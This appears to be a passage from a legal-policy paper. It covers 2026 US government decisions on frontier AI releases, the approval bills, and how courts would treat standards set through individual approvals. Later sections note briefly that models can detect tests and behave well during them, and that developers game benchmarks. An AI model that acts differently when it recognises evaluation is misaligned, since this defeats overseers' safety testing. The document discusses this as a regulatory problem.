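The drone exemptions are the best evidence that an approval can govern an industry without formally binding it. Pro Drones could have asked for different conditions, but would have faced a full analysis and probably a comment period. Most companies wanted to start flying, so they asked for what the FAA had already granted. If the AI agency approved a matching safety case in a month but took a year to review an unusual one, 400 hours could become the industry standard before the agency refused anyone.

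Early standards can also become looser. The FAA dropped its medical certificate requirement for drone pilots about six months after the first exemptions, and the 2016 rule replaced the old pilot certificates with a written test. Developer B might likewise benefit if the agency found, after a few approvals, that the last 150 hours of testing rarely turned up anything.

That may be less likely for frontier AI. Drone operators all wanted easier conditions, and a light drone that crashes on a closed set can do only limited damage. An official who accepts less testing for a frontier model risks much more, and Developer A, which has already paid for 400 hours of testing, has no reason to help competitors win approval with fewer.

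E-cigarette companies had the least chance to influence the standard, and misunderstanding it could hurt them most. They were already selling their products, and by the time the FDA explained what was missing, they could only start again with new studies. Drone companies could read a successful application before writing their own. Developer B's position is between these two. It can read Developer A's approval if the agency publishes it, but it will not know whether 400 hours was a requirement until the agency decides B's own application.

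## US government decisions on frontier AI models in 2026, and the approval bills

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to decide when particular frontier models could reach the public. It relied on an executive order, a letter under the export-control laws, and a request to a company, which could in theory have refused. It had no approval statute like the one in the invented example. Three bills in Congress would create something closer to the invented agency.

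### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The progressive think tank Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by refusing to stifle AI innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order therefore asks developers to cooperate. The National Security Agency tests a model's hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". Officials had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for these models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to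 Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains what a developer may do under it:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else gets the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes the disclaimer in section 3(c) that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

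The order gave general reasons for the policy but set no public standard that a model had to meet, and it bound only federal officials. They were to design the framework "with AI developers", and Just Security notes that the order mentions no other group. This gave the largest companies a chance to shape the terms, whereas a comment period would have given everyone that chance.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

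Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use, on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Export law can apply to them because it can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

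Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). To ensure compliance, it shut off both models for all its customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. American customers, who had no part in the decision, also lost access because of a letter to one company about foreign users.

Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls the document an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter binds only the company that receives it, but a general rule can follow soon after. In August 2022, Commerce told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it needed licenses to sell its best AI chips to China. That October, Commerce issued rules for the whole industry, which took effect before the comment period closed.

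The government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had not received detailed written support for the government's position. On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would start restoring access the next day. The announcement, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, doesn't mention what had changed.

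Another developer could learn from this that it might lose a model over a jailbreak, but not how serious the jailbreak had to be. Researchers regularly find ways around models' safeguards, so the standard can hardly have been that no jailbreak exists. The developer also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or the government had changed its mind. The refusal in the invented example is unfair to Developer B in some ways, but Developer B can at least read the number it has to beat.

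### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 16 the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested that the Fable 5 ban might show how the administration would regulate AI in practice. On June 26 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to open them to everyone that day. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news".

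*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of government vetting to become the "long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay had lasted twelve days.

The request was the only reason OpenAI gave for the delay. It was not legally binding, and its importance depends on why OpenAI agreed.

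The Center for American Progress is sure that OpenAI noticed what happened to Anthropic, and treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the GPT-5.6 delay settled that the government was making policy for the industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The timing supports both views, since the delay began two weeks after the ban. However, OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. Just Security describes a policy paper that OpenAI published on the day of the executive order, and quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that no lab should decide alone about releasing advanced systems. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory evaluations, so it might have accepted a short delay without any threat.

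The ban probably influenced OpenAI, though the public evidence doesn't show how much. There is fairly good public evidence that two companies changed their releases because of what the government wanted. The evidence that the first decision set a standard for the second is much weaker, because nobody outside the government knows whether officials examined GPT-5.6 for the same kind of weakness.

### The unpublished framework

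In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the companies taking part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, will see the details.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 13 analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, the news outlet The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

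The government has a clear reason to classify test questions, because they could show attackers which hacking tasks worry it or let developers train their models to pass. But that is a poor reason to hide the procedure, the list of covered models or how a company can contest a result.

A second voluntary program has since begun alongside the framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to do so, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be general from the start, which would avoid one problem with policymaking through individual cases. But they would come from an agreement between the government and six companies. If a regulator later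 made them a condition of approval, a seventh developer would have had no more say in them than Developer B had in the 400 hours.

### Is it a licensing system?

The administration says that companies cooperate voluntarily and that the order created no licensing requirement. Conner disagrees, arguing in his Center for American Progress article that the steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step creates one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, had already concluded on June 26 that the order was producing an involuntary approval system.

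| Decision | Reasons given in public | Who had to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2) | Security and innovation in general, with classified tests | Federal officials |
| Export controls (June 12 to 30) | Concern about a jailbreak, without detailed written support | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 request (June 26 to July 8) | None beyond the request | Nobody, formally |
| Framework (August) | Not published | Nobody, formally |

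"De facto licensing" describes the companies' situation fairly well but the law less well. A developer about to release a very capable model has strong reason to consult the government first. A legal license, however, gives its holder something to rely on, and it usually comes with criteria, a procedure and a written answer. Nothing public indicates that the go-ahead OpenAI received would bind the government if someone found a jailbreak the following week.

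Conner also writes that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. This is true of the request to OpenAI but more doubtful for the action against Anthropic, because Commerce used a statute that gives it broad power over exports. It is unclear whether Congress meant that power to cover a commercial AI service.

Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* described the administration as acting through "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Justice Jackson objected to something similar in *Chenery II*, where he accused the Court of giving the SEC power to decide without law. But by then the SEC had published two long opinions, and the managers had argued about both in court.

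### Why the APA barely reaches these decisions

In the cases from *Chenery* to *Brown-Forman*, agencies issued orders and explained them, and people could challenge those orders. Each of the 2026 decisions lacks at least one of these elements.

The executive order is outside the APA altogether, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency. The Commerce Department is an agency, but Congress exempted its export-control work from most of the APA in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, three groups of APA sections do not apply to functions that officials exercise under that statute:

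- Section 551 defines rules, orders and licenses.
- Sections 553 to 559 contain notice and comment, the hearing procedures, and the duty to explain a refusal briefly.
- Sections 701 to 706 let people sue an agency and let courts set aside arbitrary decisions.

Almost every argument in the earlier cases depends on one of these. Anthropic could not argue, as Wyman-Gordon did, that Commerce had skipped notice and comment, because Commerce was not required to provide it. A later developer could not use the APA to make Commerce explain why it treated two similar models differently.

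The remaining challenges are constitutional claims and the claim that Commerce exceeded its legal power. The second is hard to win, as *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. Commerce, citing forced labor, had put a Chinese textile company on a list of firms that need a license to receive American goods. Because of the exemption, the company could not sue under the APA and had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. The D.C. Circuit thought the company was unlikely to succeed. Anthropic might have argued that a foreigner who uses a model online does not receive an export, because the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. That argument is reasonable but may not meet this test.

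A fair notice claim would also have been difficult, since Commerce did not fine Anthropic. If Anthropic had ignored the letter and Commerce had sought a civil penalty, the export statute would have entitled the company to a formal hearing first. Wyman-Gordon got a court to hear its case by disobeying in much the same way, but it risked only a second election at first, whereas willful violations of export controls are crimes.

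OpenAI would have faced a different obstacle, because under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) courts review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request normally has none. OpenAI could have pointed to the reported "green light", since the APA counts almost any form of permission as a license. The government would have answered that OpenAI never needed permission. To win, OpenAI would probably have had to prove that officials threatened it. If they had threatened to use export controls, the exemption might have been an obstacle again.

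A free-speech claim under the First Amendment is also possible. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use regulatory threats to make companies suppress someone's speech. Courts haven't settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

The framework is the one decision that might raise an ordinary APA problem. Agencies may issue policy statements without notice and comment, and a voluntary program would probably qualify. But the Freedom of Information Act, which still applies despite the export exemption, requires agencies to publish their general policies in the Federal Register. An agency may not use an unpublished policy against someone who had no actual notice of its terms. The six companies named by AI Now have that notice, but a new developer does not, so it would have a decent objection if officials used the framework against it. However, the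 classified parts are exempt from publication, and the developer would still need a decision that a court could review.

All of this depends on the government using powers that Congress designed for other purposes. An approval statute would normally make the APA apply again, because an agency that grants or refuses approvals under the statute is issuing orders.

### The three bills

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI when Hashim and colleagues compared them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

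**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the bill closest to the invented statute. Independent verification organizations would test the models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on December 3 in a press release carried by the Targeted News Service.

**The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

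**The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verifiers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the original July 23 bill. That bill's Republican lead, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version.

None of the approval bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again in the next one.

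### Would general standards come before the first approval?

SAFE comes nearest to requiring this, because the government would have to write a standard before a model could meet it. If the regulator has to write those standards as binding rules, the public will normally get to comment on them. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once. The first individual decisions under SAFE might therefore be emergency halts, made before there was any standard to apply. Each would show the industry what the Secretary considers too dangerous, much as the Fable 5 letter did.

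One provision of SAFE could also produce standards case by case. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If each company proposes its own limit, the first one the center accepts could serve as a precedent in the next negotiation, like the 400 hours. The center could avoid this by publishing a general limit first.

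Whether standards come before applications matters most under MONITOR, since a developer could release nothing without approval. If the final statute requires the regulator to issue standards before it accepts applications, Developer A will face the same published terms as everyone else. *Chenery II* lets the regulator set standards while deciding Developer A's application if the statute doesn't set that order. The regulator would also face commercial pressure to do so, because companies would want answers long before a rulemaking could finish.

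A first approval would decide the least under FRONTIER. Without binding federal standards, the government would reveal its views mainly through the models it blocked, and developers would learn the rest from what the verifiers accept. A verifier that had passed one company's safety case after 400 hours of testing might well ask the next company for the same amount of testing. A private organization would then have set the standard, and the APA doesn't apply to private organizations unless a statute makes them part of the agency's decision.

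### Reasons, publication and outsiders

The bills' sponsors have emphasized disclosure by companies more than disclosure by the regulator. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "increased transparency from frontier labs" along with government oversight and due process. The July version of FRONTIER would create a public registry of large frontier developers and make them report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The registry would show who is building frontier models, but not why a regulator found one of those models safe enough.

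Unless a bill requires more, ordinary law would oblige the regulator to give reasons only for its refusals, and would let it remove trade secrets from the orders it published under section 552(a)(2). A published approval could easily contain little more than the company's name, the model's name and redacted passages. A sentence in the bill requiring a public summary of the evidence and the reasons for accepting it would help later applicants more than most of the reporting duties would.

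MONITOR and FRONTIER both bring in a verifier, and SAFE brings in a government evaluator. This partly addresses the concern that nobody appears against an applicant, since either can tell the regulator that a safety case is weak. But a verifier that depends on developers for its business has an incentive to judge them favorably. To address this risk, the July FRONTIER bill would have required Congress's audit office to report each year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

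Neither kind of tester represents competitors or the people who would bear the risk. Those groups would still have only the APA's weak right to appear in an informal proceeding, and the regulator could keep the application confidential. The FAA, by contrast, published Astraeus's drone petition and invited comments because it expected its decision to set a precedent. Congress could require the AI regulator to publish the application and invite comments before the first approval of each new kind of model.

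Even a careful approval statute would leave a gap unless Congress also changed the export laws. All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already holds the export power it used against Anthropic. A developer could win a reasoned approval through a public procedure and then receive an export letter the same week, with no right to APA review of the letter. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, whatever authority it uses, which would cover export letters as well as refusals of approval.

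## Would a court object? One approval tested in six versions

In the invented example, the agency approves Developer A's model after 400 hours of adversarial testing and later refuses Developer B, which has done 250 hours. The statute requires only that the risk of catastrophe be "acceptably low". If Congress passed such a statute and left ordinary court review in place, B could challenge its refusal. B's chances would depend heavily on how the agency handled the 400-hour figure.

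Most courts would start from *Chenery II* and *Bell Aerospace*. An agency may make policy while deciding a case, as long as it applies the policy to the party in that case and explains itself. The D.C. Circuit has said that the number of later cases a decision will govern "carries little weight" in deciding whether it is a rule. Judge Andre Mathis quoted that line in his dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB* (2026) and added that the majority had cited no case in which a court struck down, as improper rulemaking, a policy made through adjudication.

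The *Brown-Forman* majority goes further, requiring that the standard come from the facts of the case and help to decide it. That ruling binds courts in only four states, although Proskauer reports that Judge Richard Clifton called it "persuasive" in his dissent from the Ninth Circuit's *Cemex* decision. B might not get to choose its court, because Congress often names one in the statute.

*Brown-Forman* may not apply to approvals. Much of the majority's reasoning came from the labor statute, under which the Board's remedies must undo the effects of a violation and may not aim solely at deterring other employers. An agency that approves AI models has no violation to undo, and its job is to judge future risk. A court could therefore limit the ruling to labor remedies. But the majority also relied on the APA and *Chenery II*, which apply much more widely.

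No court has decided a case like B's, so all of these results are inferences:

| What the agency does | B's best objection | Most courts | Under *Brown-Forman* | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishes the 400-hour standard and lets B prove an equivalent | The agency should have made a rule (*Chenery II*) | B probably loses | B probably loses | None, unless the explanation is poor |
| 2. Approves A on a looser test and announces 400 hours for later applicants | The standard is prospective-only (*Wyman-Gordon*) | The announcement is invalid, but the refusal might survive | B probably wins | A new decision that does not rely on the announcement |
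| 3. Refuses to consider B's other evidence | The decision is not reasoned | B probably wins | B probably wins | A new decision that considers the evidence |
| 4. Keeps A's approval confidential | The agency used a secret precedent (Freedom of Information Act) | B wins if it can show the agency relied on the approval | Same | Disclosure and a new decision |
| 5a. Refuses B after B relied on a 200-hour approval | Reliance | B probably loses if the agency explains the change | Same | A better explanation, perhaps a transition period |
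| 5b. Fines B after B relied on a 200-hour approval | Fair notice | B probably wins | Same | No fine, but the standard stays |
| 6. Sets the standard in a case although the statute requires a regulation | The agency exceeded its powers | B probably wins | B probably wins | The agency must make a rule |

### 1. A published standard that B can answer

Here B complains that the agency set a standard for the whole industry in a case B had no part in. Most courts would reject this complaint, because any approval that gives reasons sets such a standard to some extent. Deacon cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that giving a reason for a decision ordinarily means stating a principle broader than the decision. The agency can hardly explain why A's testing was good enough without telling B something about B's own testing.

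The Sixth Circuit majority also accepted that a decision may govern later cases, provided the agency set the standard in order to resolve the dispute. The AI agency had to decide whether A's testing was adequate, and the 400 hours were part of that decision.

The word "minimum" is the weak point. The agency could approve A's application without deciding that 399 hours were too few, so B could argue that calling 400 hours a minimum did nothing to resolve it.

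The agency could probably fix this when it refuses B. The majority stressed that in Brown-Forman's case the Board had cited *Cemex* as precedent and "did nothing more", without explaining why Brown-Forman's own facts called for the new standard. This implies, although the judges did not quite say so, that an agency can still apply a badly made standard if it justifies the standard again in the later case. A careful refusal would therefore explain what B's shorter testing missed, perhaps how its model behaves when it works unsupervised for several days.

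B would do better to argue that the agency doesn't accept equivalents in practice. In *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998), the Supreme Court faulted the Board for announcing one standard and applying a stricter one. If the AI agency has rejected every substitute developers have offered, B can argue that the real standard is a flat 400 hours, which the agency has never defended.

Even if B wins this argument, a court will normally send the application back to the agency rather than approve the model, because Congress gave the judgment about acceptable risk to the agency.

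### 2. A looser test for A and a stricter one for everyone else

Suppose A had also done only 250 hours, but the agency approves its model anyway and announces that later applicants will need 400. The Board did the same thing in *Excelsior*, and both sides in *Brown-Forman* would object to it. Mathis thought agencies had a "massive" field for making policy in cases, but he gave *Excelsior* as an example of going outside it, because the Board had not applied its new policy to the employer in that case.

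The judges would disagree about B's refusal. Mathis read *Wyman-Gordon* to mean that a court should uphold a later order even if the agency announced the underlying policy improperly. The Sixth Circuit majority held that such a policy has "no precedential value", so a court must send an order that rests on it alone back to the agency.

The majority also explained that the Supreme Court had not sent Wyman-Gordon's case back to the Board because the Court's earlier decisions had already endorsed the practice in question, so further proceedings would have been pointless. No court has endorsed a 400-hour minimum for AI testing, so B could argue that this reason does not apply to its case. It could make that argument in any court, including one that rejects the rest of *Brown-Forman*.

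B also has an argument that was not available against the Board. The Board could announce a new duty for employers and still let Excelsior's election result stand. But the AI agency may approve a model only if its risk is acceptably low, even if refusing would be unfair to the developer. When it approved A after 250 hours of testing, it found that A's risk was low enough, so it has to explain why 250 hours is too little for B.

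The agency may have a good reason for treating B differently. B's model might be more capable, or researchers might have found new ways to attack models since A's approval. But announcing a new number would not be enough. This argument is untested, although it follows from the ordinary duty to treat like cases alike.

Deacon would let the agency spare A if it explained why. But even he leaves open whether courts should be less tolerant of an announcement unconnected to any pending case. He cites *Safari Club v. Zinke* (2017), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Fish and Wildlife Service should have used notice and comment for findings that blocked imports of elephant trophies from Zimbabwe. The AI agency would have a similar problem if it approved A in March and published the 400-hour figure in May in an "order" that wasn't addressed to any party.

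### 3. A number that the agency will not reconsider

B now submits evidence that specialists spent its 250 hours on the model's most dangerous abilities and found more problems than 400 hours of routine testing would have. The agency does not look at the evidence and replies that the number is 400 hours.

This is probably B's best case under the APA alone. An agency can settle a question by regulation. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the government rely on a published regulation to decide whether there were enough jobs that a person claiming disability benefits could do, instead of proving this again at every hearing.

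A precedent does not give an agency the same power. Deacon writes that an agency presumably has to be receptive when a party asks it to depart from its precedent, and has to give reasons if it keeps the precedent. The AI agency can still conclude that 400 hours is right, but it can't use its decision about A as a reason not to consider B.

Both opinions in *Brown-Forman* would help B here. The Sixth Circuit majority criticized *Cemex* as a "hard-and-fast rule" that left no room for the facts of a case. Mathis disagreed, pointing out that the Board still had to consider things like the strength of the union's support and the effect of the employer's violations, and that one of the Board's judges had refused a bargaining order because the violations were too minor. He could not have defended a number with no exceptions that way.

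The agency might say that it needs a fixed number because hours are easy to count, while arguments about the quality of testing could last months. That is a reasonable argument for writing a rule, but a less convincing excuse for ignoring evidence before a rule exists, particularly when only a handful of companies build frontier models and the agency has few applications to read.

B may still lose after the agency has read its evidence, because a court can make the agency consider B's argument but will seldom tell the agency to accept it.

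### 4. An approval that B never saw

If the refusal cites A's confidential approval, B should win under the Freedom of Information Act's publication requirement. *Brown-Forman* doesn't change this because it concerned a published standard.

B's victory might be brief, because the agency could send B a redacted copy of the approval, consider its response and refuse again. Deacon notes that even where the Constitution requires notice of a standard, an agency may be able to give it during the case, as long as it does so before deciding. B's constitutional claim would be weak anyway, because a company probably has no property right in an approval it has never held.

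If the refusal does not mention A, B would have trouble proving where the 400 hours came from. Courts normally review the reasons an agency gave and the record it compiled, and they rarely let a challenger search for hidden reasons without strong evidence of bad faith.

But the agency cannot defend its decision with a precedent it hides. It would have to justify 400 hours from the evidence in B's own record. If it wrote instead that its "experience" supported the figure, B could ask what experience it meant, and that experience might be a single approval that B was not allowed to read.

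A might go to court in this version. Under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), a company can challenge an agency's decision to release its confidential information. If the agency planned to give B a copy of the approval, A could sue to keep B, a competitor, from seeing the details of its security arrangements. A's claim to keep the number of testing hours secret would be weaker, but the lawsuit could still delay B's application.

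### 5. An applicant that relied on an earlier approval

Suppose the agency had previously approved a third developer's model and required only 200 hours of testing. B relied on that approval when it trained its model and planned its testing, and it tested for 250 hours. The agency then raises the requirement to 400 hours in B's own case.

This avoids the objection that the agency should have made a rule, at least in most courts, because the agency has applied the new standard to the party in front of it and the standard decides the outcome. *Brown-Forman* would probably allow it too if the agency tied the change to something about B's model. However, B is now the company that gets no warning of the new standard.

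The Sixth Circuit majority did not decide whether it was unfair for the Board to apply *Cemex* retroactively to Brown-Forman, because it thought that question arises only once an agency has made a standard properly. Mathis did consider it, using the circuit's three-factor test, which looks at the party's reliance on earlier law, the effect on the statute's purpose and any injustice. He thought Brown-Forman failed the test because no earlier policy had allowed it to coerce its workers.

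B is more sympathetic because it did what the agency had previously accepted, but it would probably still lose a challenge to the refusal. The statute exists to keep dangerous models off the market, and B can run another 150 hours of tests. A court would mainly check whether the agency acknowledged changing its position and addressed B's reliance on the earlier approval. If the agency raised the required hours of testing without mentioning that approval, the court would probably send the case back to the agency.

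Under Deacon's approach, the court would also ask whether the agency had considered other ways to ease the change, such as letting B offer the model to a few customers under supervision while testing continued. Delay could be expensive for B if competitors released better models in the meantime. But judges are unlikely to make an agency accept a risk it considers too high just because waiting costs the developer money.

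A fine would be different. Suppose B already had an approval that let it update its model after "adequate testing", and the agency fined it for releasing an update after 250 hours of testing instead of 400. A court would probably cancel the fine for lack of fair notice but leave the 400-hour requirement in place for B's next update.

The agency might not be able to impose the fine itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties. Deacon wrote that year that the decision had reduced agencies' power to decide such cases "to an as-yet-unknown degree". The Court relied on the similarity between securities fraud and fraud claims that juries had long decided, so it is hard to know how the ruling would apply to penalties for too little AI testing.

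### 6. A statute that requires regulations

Finally, suppose the statute says that the agency "shall set testing standards by regulation". *Chenery II* lets an agency choose between regulation and adjudication unless Congress has already chosen, and even Deacon accepts that exception. The *Brown-Forman* majority would rule for B even more readily.

The parties would instead argue about the word "standards". The agency could say that the 400-hour figure was only its view of the evidence in one application. A court would interpret the word for itself. The agency would probably have set a standard if it had published the figure and held two developers to it, but probably not if it had only told B that B's tests overlooked an important danger.

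In a harder case, the agency has issued a regulation that does not mention hours. If the regulation requires "adequate independent testing", the agency can decide what is adequate one application at a time. If it lists four specific tests, B can argue that the list is complete and that the agency must amend the regulation before demanding anything else. Deacon thinks a court should simply ask whether the regulation allows the new requirement, explicitly or by implication.

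Winning might not help B much. If there is no regulation yet, the agency may conclude that it can't approve anyone until it writes one. A court can order an agency to do what the law requires, but the rulemaking could still take years. A would keep its approval unless someone challenged it in time, so B's victory could leave A as the only developer with a model on the market.

### Who would bring the case

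A won its approval, and courts do not normally hear appeals from the winning party. A may dislike a condition, such as the duty to halt its model after serious incidents, but challenging the condition could put the whole approval at risk.

B usually has to wait to sue until the agency refuses its application. By then, the deadline for challenging A's approval has probably passed, because statutes that send agency decisions straight to an appeals court often allow only about 60 days. B can still challenge the standard as the agency applied it to B, as Brown-Forman did with *Cemex*.

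B may decide not to sue, because another 150 hours of testing could cost less than a lawsuit and B will need the same agency's approval for its next model.

The lawsuit would also be slow. More than two and a half years passed between the Board's announcement of the *Cemex* standard and the first appeals court ruling on whether the Board had made it properly. By June 2026, according to Bonett and McGovern, the Board had issued at least three bargaining orders of this type. A frontier developer that waited that long might win the right to a new decision on a model it no longer wanted to sell. If it ran the extra tests in the meantime and got its approval, the court might dismiss the case because there was nothing left to decide.

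Members of the public took no part in A's case. To sue, they would need to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the injury is a slightly higher risk of catastrophe for everyone. Section 553 of the APA allows them to petition the agency to make a rule, but judges rarely overturn an agency's refusal to do so.

### How a lenient first approval could last for years

In all six versions, the agency asks for more than B has done, so B has a reason to sue. Now suppose the agency is under pressure to decide quickly and approves A after only 100 hours of testing. It also accepts, on little evidence, A's claim that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognizes a test.

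B copies the argument, does its own 100 hours and gets its approval. Five more applications follow, and the agency's staff reuse the reasoning each time. The agency has refused no one, so no one in the industry has a reason to sue. The APA does not require the agency to explain an approval, so outsiders may not know how weak the evidence was.

The usual tests would not detect this. The agency applied its standard to A, as Shahriari-Parsa would require. The standard came from the facts of A's application and decided the outcome, so it would probably satisfy *Brown-Forman* too.

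Shahriari-Parsa's test works best when two opposing sides, such as a union and an employer, argue about the standard. An approval has only one party, A, which gains when the agency accepts weak evidence.

The agency might want to be stricter, perhaps after a serious incident or a change of leadership. Suppose it refuses the eighth applicant, which has also done 100 hours. That developer is the first with a good reason to sue, and it can cite the seven earlier approvals. The agency should be able to win if it acknowledges the change and points to new evidence. But this would be the first time a judge reviewed the 100-hour practice, and the complaint would be that the agency had become too strict.

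The agency may also find it awkward to say that the first seven approvals were mistakes, because people are still using those models. Withdrawing an approval is generally harder than refusing one. Under section 558 of the APA, an agency usually has to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to withdraw the license. The agency can skip these steps when public safety requires faster action, but it would then have to argue that models it had called acceptably safe were now an urgent danger. It might prefer to tell the court that 100 hours had been enough at the time, which would leave the seven models on the market under the lenient standard.

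## Whether frontier AI standards should grow out of individual approvals

Courts would mostly let an AI agency set its standards one approval at a time, and they would seldom review standards that were too lenient. Congress therefore has to decide whether this is a sensible way to regulate frontier AI. The main reason to do it is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well, though the agency would learn almost everything from a few companies, which is the main reason not to.

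### Why an agency might start with approvals

An agency that wrote a detailed testing rule today could easily pick a bad measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), shaped by more than 100 people from research, industry, government and civil society, describes AI auditing as "developing but still immature". Developers regularly game new benchmarks, or their models soon reach the top score. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

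The 400 hours of adversarial testing in the invented example could fail because a model that recognized the tests might behave well throughout. If a rule required those hours, every developer would have to pay for evidence that meant little, and the agency would need months to change the rule.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how long a rule change might take. The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the final text can go through another 90 days of review. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts about seven to twelve months, not counting drafting. Asking ten or more companies the same questions can require a separate clearance, which may take up to 208 days.

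Mark and Scher conclude that Congress should exempt AI approval regulation from parts of this process, including parts of the APA. An exemption from notice and comment would not change the approvals themselves, because the APA does not require either for orders. It would mostly remove public comment from the later general rules, which would be outsiders' first chance to comment. A narrower exemption would probably be enough. Congress could let the agency issue an urgent testing rule immediately, take comments afterward and replace the rule within a year.

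Another argument for approvals is that safety cases differ too much for one rule to fit them. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- The robber is an infant (the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe).
- The robber is in jail (the developer's restrictions prevent one).
- The robber does not steal (the model could cause one but won't).
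- The head of the security service says the diamond is safe (a trustworthy AI advisor vouches for the model).

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved. Adversarial testing has a different purpose in each case. If a developer says its model is too weak, testers have to look for hidden abilities. If the developer relies on restrictions, testers have to try to get around them. There is no reason to expect both jobs to take 400 hours.

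This is a good argument against a single number, but it also weakens the case for relying on precedent. If Developer A relied on restrictions and Developer B says its model is too weak to be dangerous, the agency can learn little from A's approval about how much testing B needs.

Safety-case researchers are cautious about their methods. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to be "somewhat experimental" and warned decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods were more robust. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still described the methods as nascent and doubted whether safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technical systems, suit a technology that changes this fast. A safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense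 of safety.

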